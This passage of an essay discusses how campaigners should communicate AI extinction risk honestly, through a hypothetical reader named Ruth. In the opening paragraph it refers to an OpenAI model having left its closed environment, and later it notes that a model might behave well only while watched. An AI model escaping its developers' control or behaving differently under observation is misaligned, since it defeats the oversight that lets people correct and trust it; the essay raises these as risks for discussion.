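The fact doesn't justify the reassurance, because a system can escape its developers' control without consciousness, just as a virus can spread without it. People could see that the OpenAI model had left its closed environment without settling whether it was aware of anything. If the institute's message makes Ruth less afraid of a takeover because she thinks AI isn't conscious, she still mistakenly believes that only a conscious machine could be dangerous, but now she finds that belief comforting.

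The institute was mainly trying to help people understand bias, but some of its advice is true and also useful for talking about extinction risk. People choose what to train AI on, how to test it and when to release it. Telling Ruth this can weaken the idea that AI is a force of nature, because it shows her that people are making decisions that a law could change. It becomes misleading only if she concludes that those people already have everything under control.

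False claims about remedies can do harm even when they get people to act. If a campaigner tells Ruth that testing will make AI safe, she may help pass a testing law and then oppose stronger measures because she thinks the problem is solved. If a tested model then causes a disaster, she may stop trusting both the campaigner and the law. The campaigner should explain what testing can find and that a model might behave well only while people are watching.

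Raising concern isn't good in itself. Soares's audience left his talk with higher estimates of the risk, which is an improvement only if those estimates are closer to the truth. Fear is also unpleasant, and a teenager who already lies awake worrying about AI gains nothing from a more frightening film. Roniger advised people who communicate about AI risk to decide whether they want to raise concern as much as possible or to a particular level. A campaigner who wants people to have accurate beliefs has to accept that some people should worry less.

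How the campaigner raises concern also matters. A frightening fact can be a good reason to be afraid, so appealing to fear isn't always manipulative. But choosing a story because it tested well, while knowing that it misrepresents the danger, takes advantage of people who can't check it. Ruth could fairly ask to see the evidence for the threat and for the remedy, and the campaigner's reasons for doubting either, before spending an evening on her letter.
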